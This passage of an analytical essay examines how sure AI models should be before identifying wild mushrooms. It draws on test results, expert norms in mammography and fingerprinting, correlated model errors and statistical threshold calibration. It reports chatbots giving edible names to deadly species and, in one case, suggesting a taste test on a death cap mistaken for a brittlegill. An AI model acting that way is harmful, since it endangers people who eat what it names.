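These figures appear to pool the answers of several models, since a single model tested on 20 death caps could score only in multiples of 5%, not 46% or 17%. Quesma also gives error rates for individual models across all the poisonous species. Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.7 Flash, the leaders in the first round of testing, misidentified about 12% of the poisonous mushrooms as edible species, and Qwen3.8 27B misidentified more than a third. Muse Spark 1.2 had a low error rate, but only because it often declined to guess.

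Suppose someone eats every mushroom the model names as edible, and one in a hundred of the mushrooms they photograph is poisonous. If the model gives edible names to 12% of the poisonous mushrooms and 95% of the edible ones, then out of 100,000 mushrooms it would give edible names to 120 poisonous ones and 94,050 edible ones. About 1 in 785 of the mushrooms the person ate would be poisonous. If only a tenth of those were deadly, the risk would still be about 1 in 8,000 per mushroom eaten, compared with the one in a million that a very cautious forager might accept.

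### Free to answer and to warn

Chatbot users don't normally ask for just a list of five Latin names, so Quesma also asked nine models "What mushroom is that?" and let them answer freely. The test used 360 photographs of 19 poisonous species and produced 3,240 answers. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the only wrong answer that came with no warning, calling a brown roll-rim, a deadly species, a shiitake. Quesma mentions four other serious errors, two by Claude Fable 5.1 and two by Claude Sonnet 5, but those answers included some caution about the identification.

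The models were no more accurate at naming species when they could express doubt. Gemini 3.8 Flash named the right species in 64% of the photographs, Claude Fable 5.1 in 49%, and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. Quesma compares GPT-6 Astra's result with its 54% in the forced test, but 54% is also its score on the full set of 1,040 photographs, so some of the drop may come from comparing different pictures.

The post includes three full sets of answers, which Quesma picked by hand, so they don't show how common each kind of answer is. For the photograph of the brown roll-rim, all eight models named an edible species first. Five said shiitake, two said scaly sawgill and one said shaggy parasol, though seven of the eight told the user not to eat it. A user who checked one chatbot against another could easily have got the same wrong name twice and felt surer of it. Agreement is weak evidence if the same feature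 misled all the models, just as it is among committee members who learned from the same books. Here that feature may have been the cracked brown cap, which most of the answers mentioned.

### A name with a warning attached

An AI model that tentatively identifies a mushroom as a shiitake but warns against eating it has named the species while declining to say that the mushroom is safe. Someone listing the fungi in a park can use the name and ignore the warning without harm. For a cook, the answer works as an abstention only if the cook follows the warning.

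Suppose a model misidentifies 12% of poisonous mushrooms as edible species and adds a warning every time. Nobody is harmed if every cook obeys the warning, but if one in ten ignores it and trusts the name, cooks will eat 1.2% of the poisonous mushrooms they photograph. If the model had replied only "I can't tell from this picture", those cooks would not have had an edible name to trust.

There is little evidence on how many people follow the safety advice that AI tools give. 千龙网's *用AI鉴别毒蘑菇，结果人进了ICU……AI为啥会掉链子？* (2026), an article by fact-checkers in Hangzhou, describes a man who cooked wild mushrooms after an AI tool identified them as non-toxic. He ended up in intensive care with acute kidney failure and muscle breakdown. The fact-checkers then gave one mushroom photograph to several AI tools. Some labelled the mushroom poisonous, some named a genus and some explained how to identify it,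 but all included safety advice. The article doesn't quote the answer the man received, so it is unclear whether he ignored similar advice.

Other reports have similar gaps. 新浪网's *食品安全丨被AI识图误导，食用有毒菌后进ICU……遇事不决问AI？* (2026) describes warnings from local disease-control agencies and poisonings in several parts of China after people used AI to check wild mushrooms. *Why AI might be behind a surge in cases of mushroom poisoning* (Yang, 2026) reports that French specialists who monitor poisonings suspect AI identification caused an increase in cases. But a good mushroom season could also increase both poisonings and the use of AI to identify mushrooms. People who obey a warning don't go to hospital, so hospital cases can't show how often the warnings work.

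In *Foraging and AI*, the educator chaoticforager says friends have long sent photographs asking "Can I eat this?" In the past couple of years, some have started to include the name ChatGPT gave them. These friends are doing roughly what the warnings recommend, since they ask a human before eating, but people who trust the chatbot completely have no reason to write to an educator.

A warning against eating the mushroom also comes too late for someone who has already eaten it. *Amatoxin Intoxication and Wild Mushroom Poisoning*, a medical review, cautions that recognition apps may falsely reassure people and so delay treatment. An app that gives the name of an edible species can therefore harm someone who has eaten death caps, even if they read the full warning.

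Until someone measures how cooks respond to warnings, developers should count it as a wrong commitment when a model gives a poisonous mushroom the name of an edible species, even if the answer includes a warning. The warning probably stops some people from eating the mushroom, but users can't tell which names to distrust when every answer carries the same warning.

Models can name poisonous species on much weaker evidence. The Hangzhou fact-checkers also describe a woman in Hong Kong who found an unfamiliar small crab in her family's cooked seafood. An AI tool identified it as a highly poisonous species, and she threw the whole dish away. If the tool had been wrong, she would have lost only a meal. Someone who eats only what is 99.9% certain to be safe should discard food that has even a 0.1% chance of being poisonous, so a model can mention a death cap as a possibility even when the evidence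 for it is very weak.

### What one photograph leaves out

The features that separate an edible mushroom from a deadly one are often missing from the photograph. According to idw, a German science news service, beginners who don't dig up the base of the stem have little besides gill colour to tell field mushrooms and their relatives from death caps. 张 gives a similar example from China, where people confuse a deadly white *Amanita* with an edible white termite mushroom. The *Amanita* has a ring on the stem and a cup at the base, while the termite mushroom has no ring and a very long, root-like base that reaches down to an insect nest.

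More photographs help with some of this. Quesma quotes a project on the nature-recording site iNaturalist that asks for at least three pictures of each fungus: one of the place where it grows, one of the cap, and one of the stem and gills. But a photograph can't record a smell, and a spore print takes hours to make.

A photograph limits how sure even a perfect model could be. Suppose a photograph taken from above fits a field mushroom and a death cap equally well, and nine in ten of the mushrooms in the area that look like this are field mushrooms. The model should then be 90% confident that the mushroom is edible. A model that reported 99.99% would be overconfident.

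More evidence can change that. Suppose the forager digs up the base and sees no cup, and that this happens with 99.9% of field mushrooms but only 5% of death caps, for example when the cup has broken off. The odds become

9 × (0.999/0.05) = about 180 to 1,

which is a probability of 99.4%. Next, the forager makes a spore print, which comes out dark brown. If 99% of prints from field mushrooms would look like this, and only one in a thousand from death caps would, through some mix-up, then the odds become

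180 × (0.99/0.001) = about 178,000 to 1,

or a probability of about 99.9994%. These numbers are invented, and they assume that the two checks fail independently. Still, they show how the foragers' procedure can reach a level of certainty that a photograph can't.

The starting odds also depend on location, as in the California outbreak that Brandecker and colleagues investigated. Where death caps are as common as field mushrooms, the same photograph supports only 50% confidence. Chat models may not use location well, since their results did not improve when Quesma told them that a photograph came from Denmark.

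### Asking for the missing feature

A model that can't identify a mushroom from one photograph can still tell the user what to check next. Quesma counted how often each model asked for more evidence, such as a picture of the underside, a spore print or the habitat. The last two columns of this table are calculated from those figures, treating every answer that didn't name the right species as wrong.

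| | Named the right species | Asked for more when right | Asked for more when wrong | Answered without asking | Right among those answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64% | 32% | 81% | 50% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 49% | 71% | 98% | 15% | 93% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 44% | 68% | 100% | 14% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 88% | 100% | 4% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 17% | 31% | 96% | 15% | 78% |

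If an answer without a request for anything else counts as a commitment, Gemini 3.8 Flash committed on 50% of the photographs (its coverage) and was wrong on 14% of those (its selective risk). It named more species correctly than the other models, but it was also the most likely to give a wrong name without asking for anything else. GLM-5.3 Flash, a much cheaper model, committed on only about 51 photographs and was right every time. This is a good result, but the sample is small, and a model with a true error rate of 5% would still get 51 in a row right about one time in fourteen.

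All of these photographs showed poisonous mushrooms, so the test can't show how often the models ask for more evidence before naming a mushroom that really is edible. The ideal model for a cook would ask every time, since one picture is never enough. Someone who only wants to know what is growing on the lawn would find constant requests a nuisance, and would learn more from a request if it came mainly when the model was likely to be wrong. Claude Sonnet 5 asked about three times as often when it was wrong as when it was right.

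Some checks that models ask users to make are risky. One of Quesma's hand-picked photographs shows a death cap from above, and several models mistook it for a brittlegill (*Russula*), a group with many edible species. Two of them then suggested tasting a tiny piece and spitting it out. This is a standard way to tell brittlegill species apart, but it is meant only for mushrooms already known to be brittlegills. A model should ask for checks that could reveal a deadly lookalike before suggesting a taste test.

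The same photograph shows a weakness in naming only the genus. Quesma classed two of the nine answers as "genus only", but they named *Russula*, and the death cap is an *Amanita*. Hearing "some kind of brittlegill" (*Russula*) may reassure a cook who would have reason to worry about "some kind of *Amanita*". Naming just the genus is a useful way to abstain only if the model is sure of the genus or also mentions any deadly lookalikes from other genera.

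Identification apps can already give partial answers. According to *Evaluating species identification apps as a tool for small plot-based surveys*, the plant app Flora Incognita gives no name when its best suggestion scores below 0.2, and several names when the score is between 0.2 and 0.7. A list of candidates resembles a birder's "slash", and for mushrooms it should include any poisonous species that the picture can't rule out. ID-Logics, an app described by idw, narrows the possible species as users enter the features they observe, and its videos explain how to check each feature.

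A chat model could combine these methods, and one answer to the death cap photograph came close. The model wrote that it couldn't reliably identify the mushroom and that the cap looked like a brittlegill's. It added that the deadly death cap can also be green, so the user had to check the stem for a ring and its base for a cup, neither of which was visible. It then requested pictures of the gills and the whole mushroom, with the base dug carefully out of the soil.

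## Should an AI's threshold follow the experts' norms?

A developer who has a model prompt users for a picture of the stem base borrows part of the foragers' procedure, but still has to decide how sure the model must be before it gives a name. The developer might look for a figure among people who already do the job, but their norms differ widely.

| | Mushroom foraging | Rare-bird records | Mammography | Fingerprint comparison |
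|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Eat the mushroom | Add the record to the official list | Recommend a biopsy | Report that two prints have the same source |
| Who bears a mistake | Whoever eats it | People who use the list | The woman screened | The suspect |
| What abstaining costs | A meal | A true record may stay off the list | A later diagnosis, if it is cancer | A clue for the police, or evidence that could clear someone |
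| What happens next | Nothing, until symptoms begin | Others can reopen the file | A pathologist examines the tissue | A second examiner checks, and a court weighs the other evidence |
| Stated norm | 100% certainty | No number; the wording varies by committee | Above a 2% chance of cancer | No number; "extremely strong support" |
| Operative threshold | Unknown | Unknown; the votes needed are public, but not how sure the voters are | Best documented; up to about 2% of the lesions that doctors watch prove to be cancer | Varies between examiners; one estimate gives an identification a weight of about 500 to 1 |

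The certainty each practice demands depends heavily on what checks follow. Cancer and poisoning can both kill, but a biopsy is followed by a laboratory result, while nobody checks a mushroom between cooking and eating it. Fingerprint examination falls in between, because a second examiner and a court review the first examiner's conclusion but may both rely on it.

All four practices give experts an accepted way to abstain, and none sets its norm by calculating the harm of a mistake. They differ in who a mistake harms. Foragers risk damaging their own livers, which gives them a reason to be careful that examiners lack. A company that sets an AI's threshold is more like an examiner because the AI's mistakes harm other people, and the company may also earn money from every answer.

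### Four ways to set the number

A developer could copy the confidence threshold that experts state, match the experts' error rate on the same items, or weigh a wrong answer against no answer the way the experts' decisions imply they do. The developer could also let the user or the company that deploys the model choose that weighting.

To compare the four, suppose a future app asks for photographs of the whole mushroom and a spore print. It names 10,000 mushrooms with well-calibrated confidence. These figures are invented, and every wrong name counts as equally bad.

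| App's confidence | Mushrooms | Wrong names |
|---|---|---|
| Above 99.9% | 5,000 | 1 |
| 99% to 99.9% | 2,000 | 10 |
| 95% to 99% | 1,000 | 29 |
| 90% to 95% | 500 | 35 |
| Below 90% | 1,500 | 450 |

Members of a mushroom society examine the same specimens. Their stated norm is 100% certainty. They name 6,000 mushrooms and get 30 wrong, an error rate of 0.5%. Their choices suggest that they actually commit at about 99% certainty, which implies a cost ratio of 99. The four methods then give these results:

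| Basis for the threshold | Threshold | Names given | Wrong names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' stated number | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Experts' error rate (0.5%) | 95% | 8,000 | 40 |
| Experts' implied cost ratio (99) | 99% | 7,000 | 11 |
| Stakes stated by someone listing fungi in a park (9) | 90% | 8,500 | 75 |
| Stakes stated by a cook (999) | 99.9% | 5,000 | 1 |

An app that copied the foragers' 100% literally would never answer. Radiologists state a usable figure, 2%, but it applies to the decision to biopsy, after extra images have been taken. Software that reads only the first mammogram is making a different decision.

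Matching the experts' error rate is harder than it sounds. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) reviews 13 studies that added AI to screening. Some used the software's default cutoff. One chose a cutoff that would send as many cases to a consensus meeting as two radiologists did. A Danish simulation with 257,671 examinations tried two cutoffs, one matched to radiologists' sensitivity and the other to their specificity.

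| Who read the mammograms | Women recalled | Cancers found per 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 2.70% | 5.74 |
| One radiologist and AI, sensitivity matched | 3.36% | 5.53 |
| One radiologist and AI, specificity matched | 2.71% | 5.13 |

With the looser of its two cutoffs, the AI recalled about 16 more women for each extra cancer it found. Both cutoffs match the experts in some sense, so somebody still has to decide whether finding one more cancer is worth recalling about 16 more women.

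Researchers also choose how close counts as a match. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, compared Google's software with the first human reader on mammograms from 115,973 British women, and allowed a margin of five percentage points. The human readers gave false alarms to 48 in every 1,000 women without cancer, so the software could have given them to almost 98 and still counted as no worse. It actually gave them to 57, and it found more of the cancers.

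A model could adopt the experts' judgement of how many times worse a wrong answer is than no answer, and its own skill would still determine how often it answers. This ratio is hard to find because researchers know little about the thresholds experts actually use in three of the four practices. It may also need adjusting, because an expert who abstains can often pass the case to a colleague, whereas an app that abstains may leave the user to guess.

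### When the user states the stakes

Only the fourth method treats the cook and the person in the park differently, but it works only if the model responds to what they say. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of four small open models on short factual questions. At a stated threshold of 75%, adding a line that told the model to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, the rate fell by 0.8 percentage points when the threshold rose from 50% to 90%, although a higher threshold should produce more abstentions.

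Moon also told the models how likely a proposed answer was to be right, so that they only had to compare that number with the threshold. They still barely responded to the threshold. Larger models do somewhat better. As Moon notes, four leading models that Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90% they all scored worse than if they had never answered.

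A company can apply the threshold itself, with a separate program like the one Wu and colleagues used, instead of relying on the model to follow it. *GLiDE* (2026), which describes a model for making quick decisions, calls this "deferral" and distinguishes it from an "I don't know" response that the model learns in training.

When Moon tried an external rule, raising the threshold could never produce more answers. But confidence that Moon had calibrated on one set of trivia questions didn't carry over well to another, where, at a threshold of 75%, the rule did worse than offering the model "I abstain" as a reply.

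The person who states the stakes may also not be the one harmed by a mistake. A cook may be feeding guests, and a company that earns money from answers has a reason to understate the harm. It would be sensible to let users raise the threshold freely but not lower it below a minimum for that kind of use. Experts in the field are the obvious people to ask for that minimum.

### The case for using experts' norms

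Expert norms draw on experience that a developer could otherwise gain only after people were hurt. Experience of this kind produced the rules on which breast lesions to watch and the warnings about lookalikes in a new country, and a developer could not learn either from a set of labelled photographs.

People can also argue with a written norm. The most developed example for AI comes from driving rather than identification. British law requires the safety principles for self-driving vehicles to aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. In *Automated vehicles*, the UK Department for Transport (2026) asked the public whether to set the standard at exactly that level. The Law Commissions had earlier put forward three options: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an at-fault accident, or safer than the average driver.

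The Department for Transport favours the "careful and competent" human driver as the standard, and rejects the average driver as too low because the average includes people who are drunk or distracted. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence thought "careful and competent" was also too low for machines that never tire. Companies in the industry replied that nobody had defined a measurable higher standard. A United Nations body adopted international rules for driverless vehicles in June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The department says the draft of those rules used much the same human standard.

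The department's draft lists behaviours that an examiner can test, such as anticipating hazards and staying within the vehicle's limits. The department decided against a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. Too few self-driving vehicles are on British roads to show whether they meet such a target, and collision figures are available only after the vehicles are in use. The draft's list is closer to the foragers' checklist than to their 100% standard, and a checklist may be the more useful part of an expert norm to copy.

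US courts have considered a similar step in a draft rule, Rule 707, quoted in *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*. When a party offered machine-generated evidence without an expert witness, a judge could admit it only if it met the conditions that already apply to a human expert's testimony. The draft would presumably have covered an AI's opinion on a fingerprint, but it concerned the reliability of the method and set no threshold for certainty. By May 2026 the committee responsible had decided not to advance it. According to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026), any version of the rule is more than three years away.

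### Where experts' norms mislead

The norms experts state can differ widely from the thresholds they actually use, so a developer who wants to copy the experts has to choose between the two. Software would also follow a stated norm far more literally than people ever have.

Experts also differ too much to provide a single standard. According to *ESR Essentials*, guidance from European breast radiologists, one AI system outperformed 61% of 101 radiologists, so whether it had reached "expert level" depends on which radiologist it is compared with. The five British screening services in the study by Kelly and colleagues recalled between 3.2% and 4.9% of women. Software that matched the highest rate would recall about 50% more women than software that matched the lowest. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) proposes reporting where a system falls in the whole range of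 human performance instead of comparing it with one average or one expert. Someone would still have to choose which level the system should match, but the choice would be visible.

The standard may also change. Berz's *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* describes a legal debate over whether doctors acquire new duties once AI outperforms them at a diagnosis. If doctors then rely on the software, their error rate will partly reflect the software's own errors, so matching that rate will be a much weaker test of the software.

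The most serious problem is that a norm works only as part of the procedure around it. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes the German system, in which two radiologists read each mammogram independently. If either is suspicious, they meet with a head radiologist, and they recall the woman only if the suspicion remains after the meeting. Each reader can reasonably flag doubtful cases because colleagues will look again.

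In a German study in the review by Sossavi and colleagues, researchers simulated skipping the meeting and recalling every woman whom either the software or one radiologist flagged. This would have recalled up to 25.5% of the women, compared with 13.4% under the normal system, and found the same number of cancers. Both rates are unusually high because of the women this centre screens. The radiologist's threshold was the same in the simulation, but each flag led to a recall instead of a discussion.

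One solution is to let the AI decide only the cases where its estimate has low uncertainty and keep the experts' procedure for the rest. RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes a Dutch simulation with 41,469 examinations. The software estimated the probability of cancer and how uncertain that estimate was. The researchers chose the cutoffs using half the data and tested them on the other half. Uncertainty was low enough for the software to decide 38% of the examinations alone, and two radiologists read the others.

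| Per 1,000 examinations | AI when certain, radiologists otherwise | Two radiologists for every examination |
|---|---|---|
| Women recalled | 23.6 | 23.9 |
| Cancers found | 6.6 | 6.7 |

This cut the radiologists' reading by 38% without noticeably changing the results. However, 19% of the women recalled would be called back without a radiologist having looked at their images first. Sarah Verboom, one of the researchers, says most women want at least one radiologist to read their mammogram, and suggests that radiologists could also review the cases the AI would recall.

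*AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) objects more generally to judging AI mainly by whether it beats human performance, because that standard treats AI as a replacement for people. The Dutch result supports this objection, since the software only had to identify the mammograms it could safely handle, not outperform two radiologists on every one.

### Stricter than a human, or less strict

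Many people would hold AI to a stricter standard than they apply to experts. *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* (Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues, 2023) found that staff in a Copenhagen radiology department would accept an error rate of 11.3% from humans but only 6.8% from AI. For *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI* (2026), Arvidsson, Widén and colleagues sent a questionnaire to 500 physicians and 500 other adults in Sweden. According to the University of Gothenburg's *AI must outperform physicians*, both groups wanted AI to be more accurate than current care, and many of the public wanted it to miss nothing in serious cases. Arvidsson replies that an AI could easily meet that last demand by saying that everyone is sick.

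Rowe (2026), in *We hold AI health advice to a standard we've never applied*, calls this a double standard, since nobody warns people away from family doctors even though estimates of diagnostic error run from 10% to 15%. Mainz, Munch and Bjerring (2023) go further in *Two Reasons for Subjecting Medical AI Systems to Lower Standards than Humans*, arguing that a hospital may sometimes be right to use an AI slightly less accurate than its doctors. A cheaper system frees money to treat other patients, and a faster one may catch a deadly disease while treatment still works.

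Mainz and colleagues' argument about speed fits the threshold formula, in which the threshold falls when waiting for a human would cause harm and rises when a better judge is available. They therefore compare the AI with the best human who could reasonably have made the decision instead, which seems the right comparison for both medical questions and mushrooms. A cook who gets no answer from the app can buy mushrooms from a shop, so the app's speed and low cost are no reason to lower its threshold.

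In *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions*, people with an eye disease ranked ways of deciding on their treatment. They cared mainly about the error rate and whether anyone checked the result. Whether a human or an AI made the decision mattered little to them.

### Ten million answers

At an error rate of 0.1%, an expert who gives 1,000 answers a year makes one mistake a year on average, while an AI that gives ten million answers makes about 10,000 mistakes.

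The total number of mistakes an AI makes isn't by itself a reason for a stricter threshold. Ten thousand experts who each made one mistake would also make 10,000 in total, and the benefit of right answers grows at the same rate as the harm of wrong ones. The total matters more if the AI's answers add to experts' answers instead of replacing them. For example, someone who would never have picked a wild mushroom without an app has taken on a new risk.

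A stronger reason for caution is that copies of one model tend to repeat the same mistake. In both large fingerprint tests, by contrast, no two examiners made the same false identification. Suppose a model always mistakes one poisonous species for an edible one but makes no other mistakes. If that species appears in 0.1% of ten million photographs, the model's error rate is 0.1%, but it is wrong for all 10,000 people who photographed the species.

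Asking a second copy of the model wouldn't help them, because it would make the same mistakes. Both copies would be wrong on about 10,000 of the ten million photographs, whereas two judges who made independent mistakes at a rate of 0.1% each would both be wrong on only ten.

Real copies fall between these extremes. The number of independent judges that *n* judges are worth is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*),

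where *r* is the correlation between their errors. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found a correlation of about 0.68 between copies of the same language model that were answering forecasting questions. Ten copies are then worth 10/(1 + 9 × 0.68), or about 1.4 independent forecasters.

Switching to another company's model helps less than one might hope, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors.

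*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) cautions that how much agreement counts as excess depends on how much one would expect from independent models, since some questions are hard for all of them. People might also fall for a tempting wrong answer. In either case, agreement among models gives a cook little reason to trust their answer.

Mammography provides an example of an error that affects a whole group. The software that Kelly and colleagues tested recalled 6.3% of women imaged on an older type of X-ray machine and 10.9% of those imaged on a newer one. Recalls could have risen sharply as soon as a clinic began using the newer machine, without any radiologist becoming more cautious. In the Swedish interview study *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography*, two participants raised the concern that a systematic fault could be catastrophic, while one radiologist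 who missed a few cancers in a day would do limited damage.

A developer can correct a shared mistake everywhere at once, but the damage depends on how long that takes. At ten million answers a year, the model with the blind spot would give about 27 dangerous names a day, or some 1,600 in the two months before anyone noticed. Developers should therefore set a limit for each dangerous lookalike instead of relying on the average, and start with a stricter threshold than they expect to need. A second check should come from a person or new evidence, such as a spore print.

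### Whether a more accurate system may answer more often

A developer would be partly right to reply that an AI that makes fewer mistakes than the experts should be allowed to answer more often, as long as its error rate is no higher than theirs. At a threshold of 99%, the invented app names 7,000 mushrooms and gets 11 wrong, while the experts name 6,000 and get 30 wrong. The app answers more often without lowering its threshold because more of its answers reach 99%.

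If the app only had to match the experts' error rate of 0.5%, it could lower its threshold to 95%. It would then give 1,000 more names, 971 right and 29 wrong. The experts treat a wrong name as 99 times as bad as a right name is good, so the right names would gain 971 points and the wrong ones would lose 2,871. The extra answers would therefore do more harm than good. The overall error rate would still look as good as the experts' because it also counts thousands of easy mushrooms.

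Adding easier cases would make this worse. If users also photographed 8,000 supermarket mushrooms and the app named them all correctly, its error rate would halve to 0.25%. The app could then make about 40 more mistakes on wild mushrooms and stay within the limit, although it had become no better at naming them.

The app should still have an error limit as a second safeguard, because its confidence may be less reliable than the example assumes. But the threshold should be based on the harm a mistake would cause. Experts' judgement of that harm is a good guide when the app's users face the same consequences and have the same alternatives. How often the app answers should depend on its own skill and evidence, even if it answers much less often than a forager with the mushroom in hand.

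## How to test whether a threshold does what it promises

Suppose a mushroom app names an edible species only when it is at least 99.9% sure, and its developer promises that at most one in 1,000 of those names will be wrong. To check this, a tester must decide which errors matter, collect cases like the ones users will bring, and establish the true species of each mushroom. The tester then sets the threshold using one set of cases and uses another to measure coverage (the share of cases the app answers) and selective risk (the share of those answers that are wrong). The checks continue after the app's release.

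### Setting up the test

Which errors matter depends on how people use the answer. For a cook, the error that matters is giving a poisonous mushroom the name of an edible one, even if the answer includes a warning. For someone listing the fungi in a park, any wrong name counts. The same answers could pass one test and fail the other, so the tester should define what counts as an error before seeing any results.

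The labels used to test the app have to be more accurate than the developer promises the app will be. If the developer promises one mistake in 1,000 answers but experts mislabel one mushroom in 200, even a perfect app will seem to make about five mistakes in 1,000. The test therefore needs specimens that experts have examined under a microscope or sequenced, and the experts shouldn't see the app's answer before they decide. Leaving out specimens the experts find difficult would make the test easier than real use.

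The test cases should be a random sample of what users send, including blurred pictures and unopened mushroom buttons, and they have to be new to the system. *A richness-sensitive Acoustic Biodiversity Index from species-level detections* (2026) describes a way to measure how much this newness matters for software that recognises animal sounds. The researchers cut recordings into short frames and split them between training and testing in two ways. One split could put frames from the same recording on both sides, while the other kept all frames from a recording on the same side. If the software does much better on the first split, it has partly learned to recognise the recordings instead of the animals. Several photographs of one mushroom could cause the same problem, and ten pictures of the same death cap are much weaker evidence than pictures of ten different ones.

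The final test cases must also be separate from those the developer used to choose the threshold, because a threshold will usually look better on those cases than on new ones. The tester should report coverage alongside selective risk.

### How many answers it takes

If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent answers is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which this chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

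*p* ≈ 3/*n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A hundred answers without an error therefore rule out only error rates above about 3%. Showing that an app is at least 99.9% reliable takes about 3,000 answers without an error, and if the app answers half the time, that means about 6,000 photographs.

*Hearing to the Unseen* tested software that recognises birds by sound. The highest score of any mistaken Coal Tit detection was 0.267, and the researchers concluded that all detections above that score were correct. That was true of the detections they had checked, but not necessarily of future ones. If they had checked 100 detections above that score, up to about 3% of future ones could still be wrong, and perhaps more, because they set the threshold just where the errors in those same detections stopped.

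When a test finds errors, the upper bound is the error rate at which that few or fewer would occur only 5% of the time. Five errors in 1,000 answers give an observed rate of 0.5% but an upper bound of about 1.05%. Allowing for a few errors requires a longer test, but it makes a good system less likely to fail by bad luck. The last column of this table shows how often a system with a true error rate of one in 10,000 answers would pass.

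| Errors allowed | Answers needed to show an error rate below 0.1% | Chance that the good system passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 3,000 | 74% |
| 1 | about 4,740 | 92% |
| 2 | about 6,300 | 97% |
| 5 | about 10,500 | 99.9% |

The developer has to choose a row before the test begins. A system with an error rate of exactly 0.1% would then have a 5% chance of passing. That chance rises to 7.6% if the developer plans for 3,000 answers but is prepared to extend the test to 4,740 after seeing one error.

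A single mistake would refute a claim of 100% certainty, but no test can verify one, because 3/*n* never reaches zero. Even three million answers without an error would support a claim of only 99.9999%.

Testing the dangerous species separately is a more efficient way to check for the worst mistakes. If one photograph in 1,000 shows a death cap, a random sample of 3,000 will include only about three. Suppose the tester instead collects photographs of 300 different death caps and the app calls none of them edible. The upper bound on its error rate for death caps is then 1%, so at most about one photograph in 100,000 would show a death cap that the app calls edible. A random sample would need about 300,000 photographs to establish the same bound.

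### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

A developer who hasn't yet chosen a threshold can use labelled cases to find one. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, describe a method for language models that suits any system that scores its answers. The scores don't have to be calibrated, but they should tend to rank right answers above wrong ones. With scores that rise with confidence, it works like this:

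1. The developer sets the highest acceptable error rate, such as 1%, and how sure to be of staying within it, such as 95%.
2. Before looking at any results, the developer lists a few candidate thresholds.
3. The system answers a set of labelled cases. For each candidate, the developer counts the answers the system would have given and how many of them were wrong.
4. The developer calculates an upper bound on the error rate for each candidate.
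5. The developer picks the loosest candidate whose upper bound is within the limit. If none passes, the limit is unattainable with that system and that amount of data.

Each extra candidate is another chance for a bad threshold to pass by luck. Dong and Shinnou's theorem allows for this by dividing the 5% risk of failure among the candidates. With five candidates, each gets 1%, so the developer needs 99% bounds instead of 95% ones. Here is an invented example with 2,000 labelled cases and a limit of 1%:

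| Threshold | Answers given | Wrong | Observed error rate | 95% upper bound | 99% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 600 | 0 | 0% | 0.50% | 0.76% |
| 99% | 1,000 | 2 | 0.20% | 0.63% | 0.84% |
| 98% | 1,200 | 4 | 0.33% | 0.76% | 0.96% |
| 95% | 1,400 | 7 | 0.50% | 0.94% | 1.14% |
| 90% | 1,600 | 14 | 0.88% | 1.36% | 1.58% |

Someone who looked only at the observed rates would choose a threshold of 90%, where the true error rate could easily be above 1%. The 99% bounds lead to a threshold of 98%, which gives 400 fewer answers.

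The developer can avoid the correction by testing the candidates in order from the strictest, using the 95% bound each time, and stopping at the first failure. This would allow a threshold of 95% in the example. The method is safe because the developer can choose a bad threshold only if the first bad one tested passes, which happens at most 5% of the time. Dong and Shinnou say they use this approach in their experiments. But their printed algorithm tries every score in the data as a candidate and continues after failures, so their theorem doesn't cover it.

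Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, prove that choosing a threshold by unrestricted search can push the error rate above the promised limit. They examine an earlier rule that picks the loosest threshold at which the number of errors plus one is at most 20% of the answers given. In an invented example with 25 calibration cases, they calculated every possible outcome and found an average error rate of about 20.8%, above the 20% limit. A lucky run of right answers can make a loose threshold look safe, and a rule that always takes the loosest passing threshold will often pick one of these.

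The excess is small, and in tests of the same rule on real questions, the error rate never went above 20.3%. The new method is safer but can leave many more questions unanswered. It uses separate data to propose thresholds, certify a safe one, loosen it slightly and test the result. On commonsense questions, Qwen2.5-32B answered almost everything under the earlier rule and got 16% of its answers wrong. Under the better version of the new method, it answered only 78% of the questions. On trivia questions, the smaller Qwen2.5-7B went from answering 35% to 0.4%. Even then, the guarantee limits only the average error rate over many repetitions of the calibration, so a particular developer could end up with a threshold whose error rate exceeds the limit.

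A guarantee also covers only the error that the researchers measured. For trivia questions, Dong and Shinnou counted an answer as right if it scored at least 0.6 on a measure of sentence similarity to the reference answer. Two sentences that differ only in a date can be very similar, so a false answer could count as right. Their method therefore limits how often answers differ from the reference in wording or meaning, which isn't quite the same as how often they are false.

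### BirdNET and the calls of 29 species

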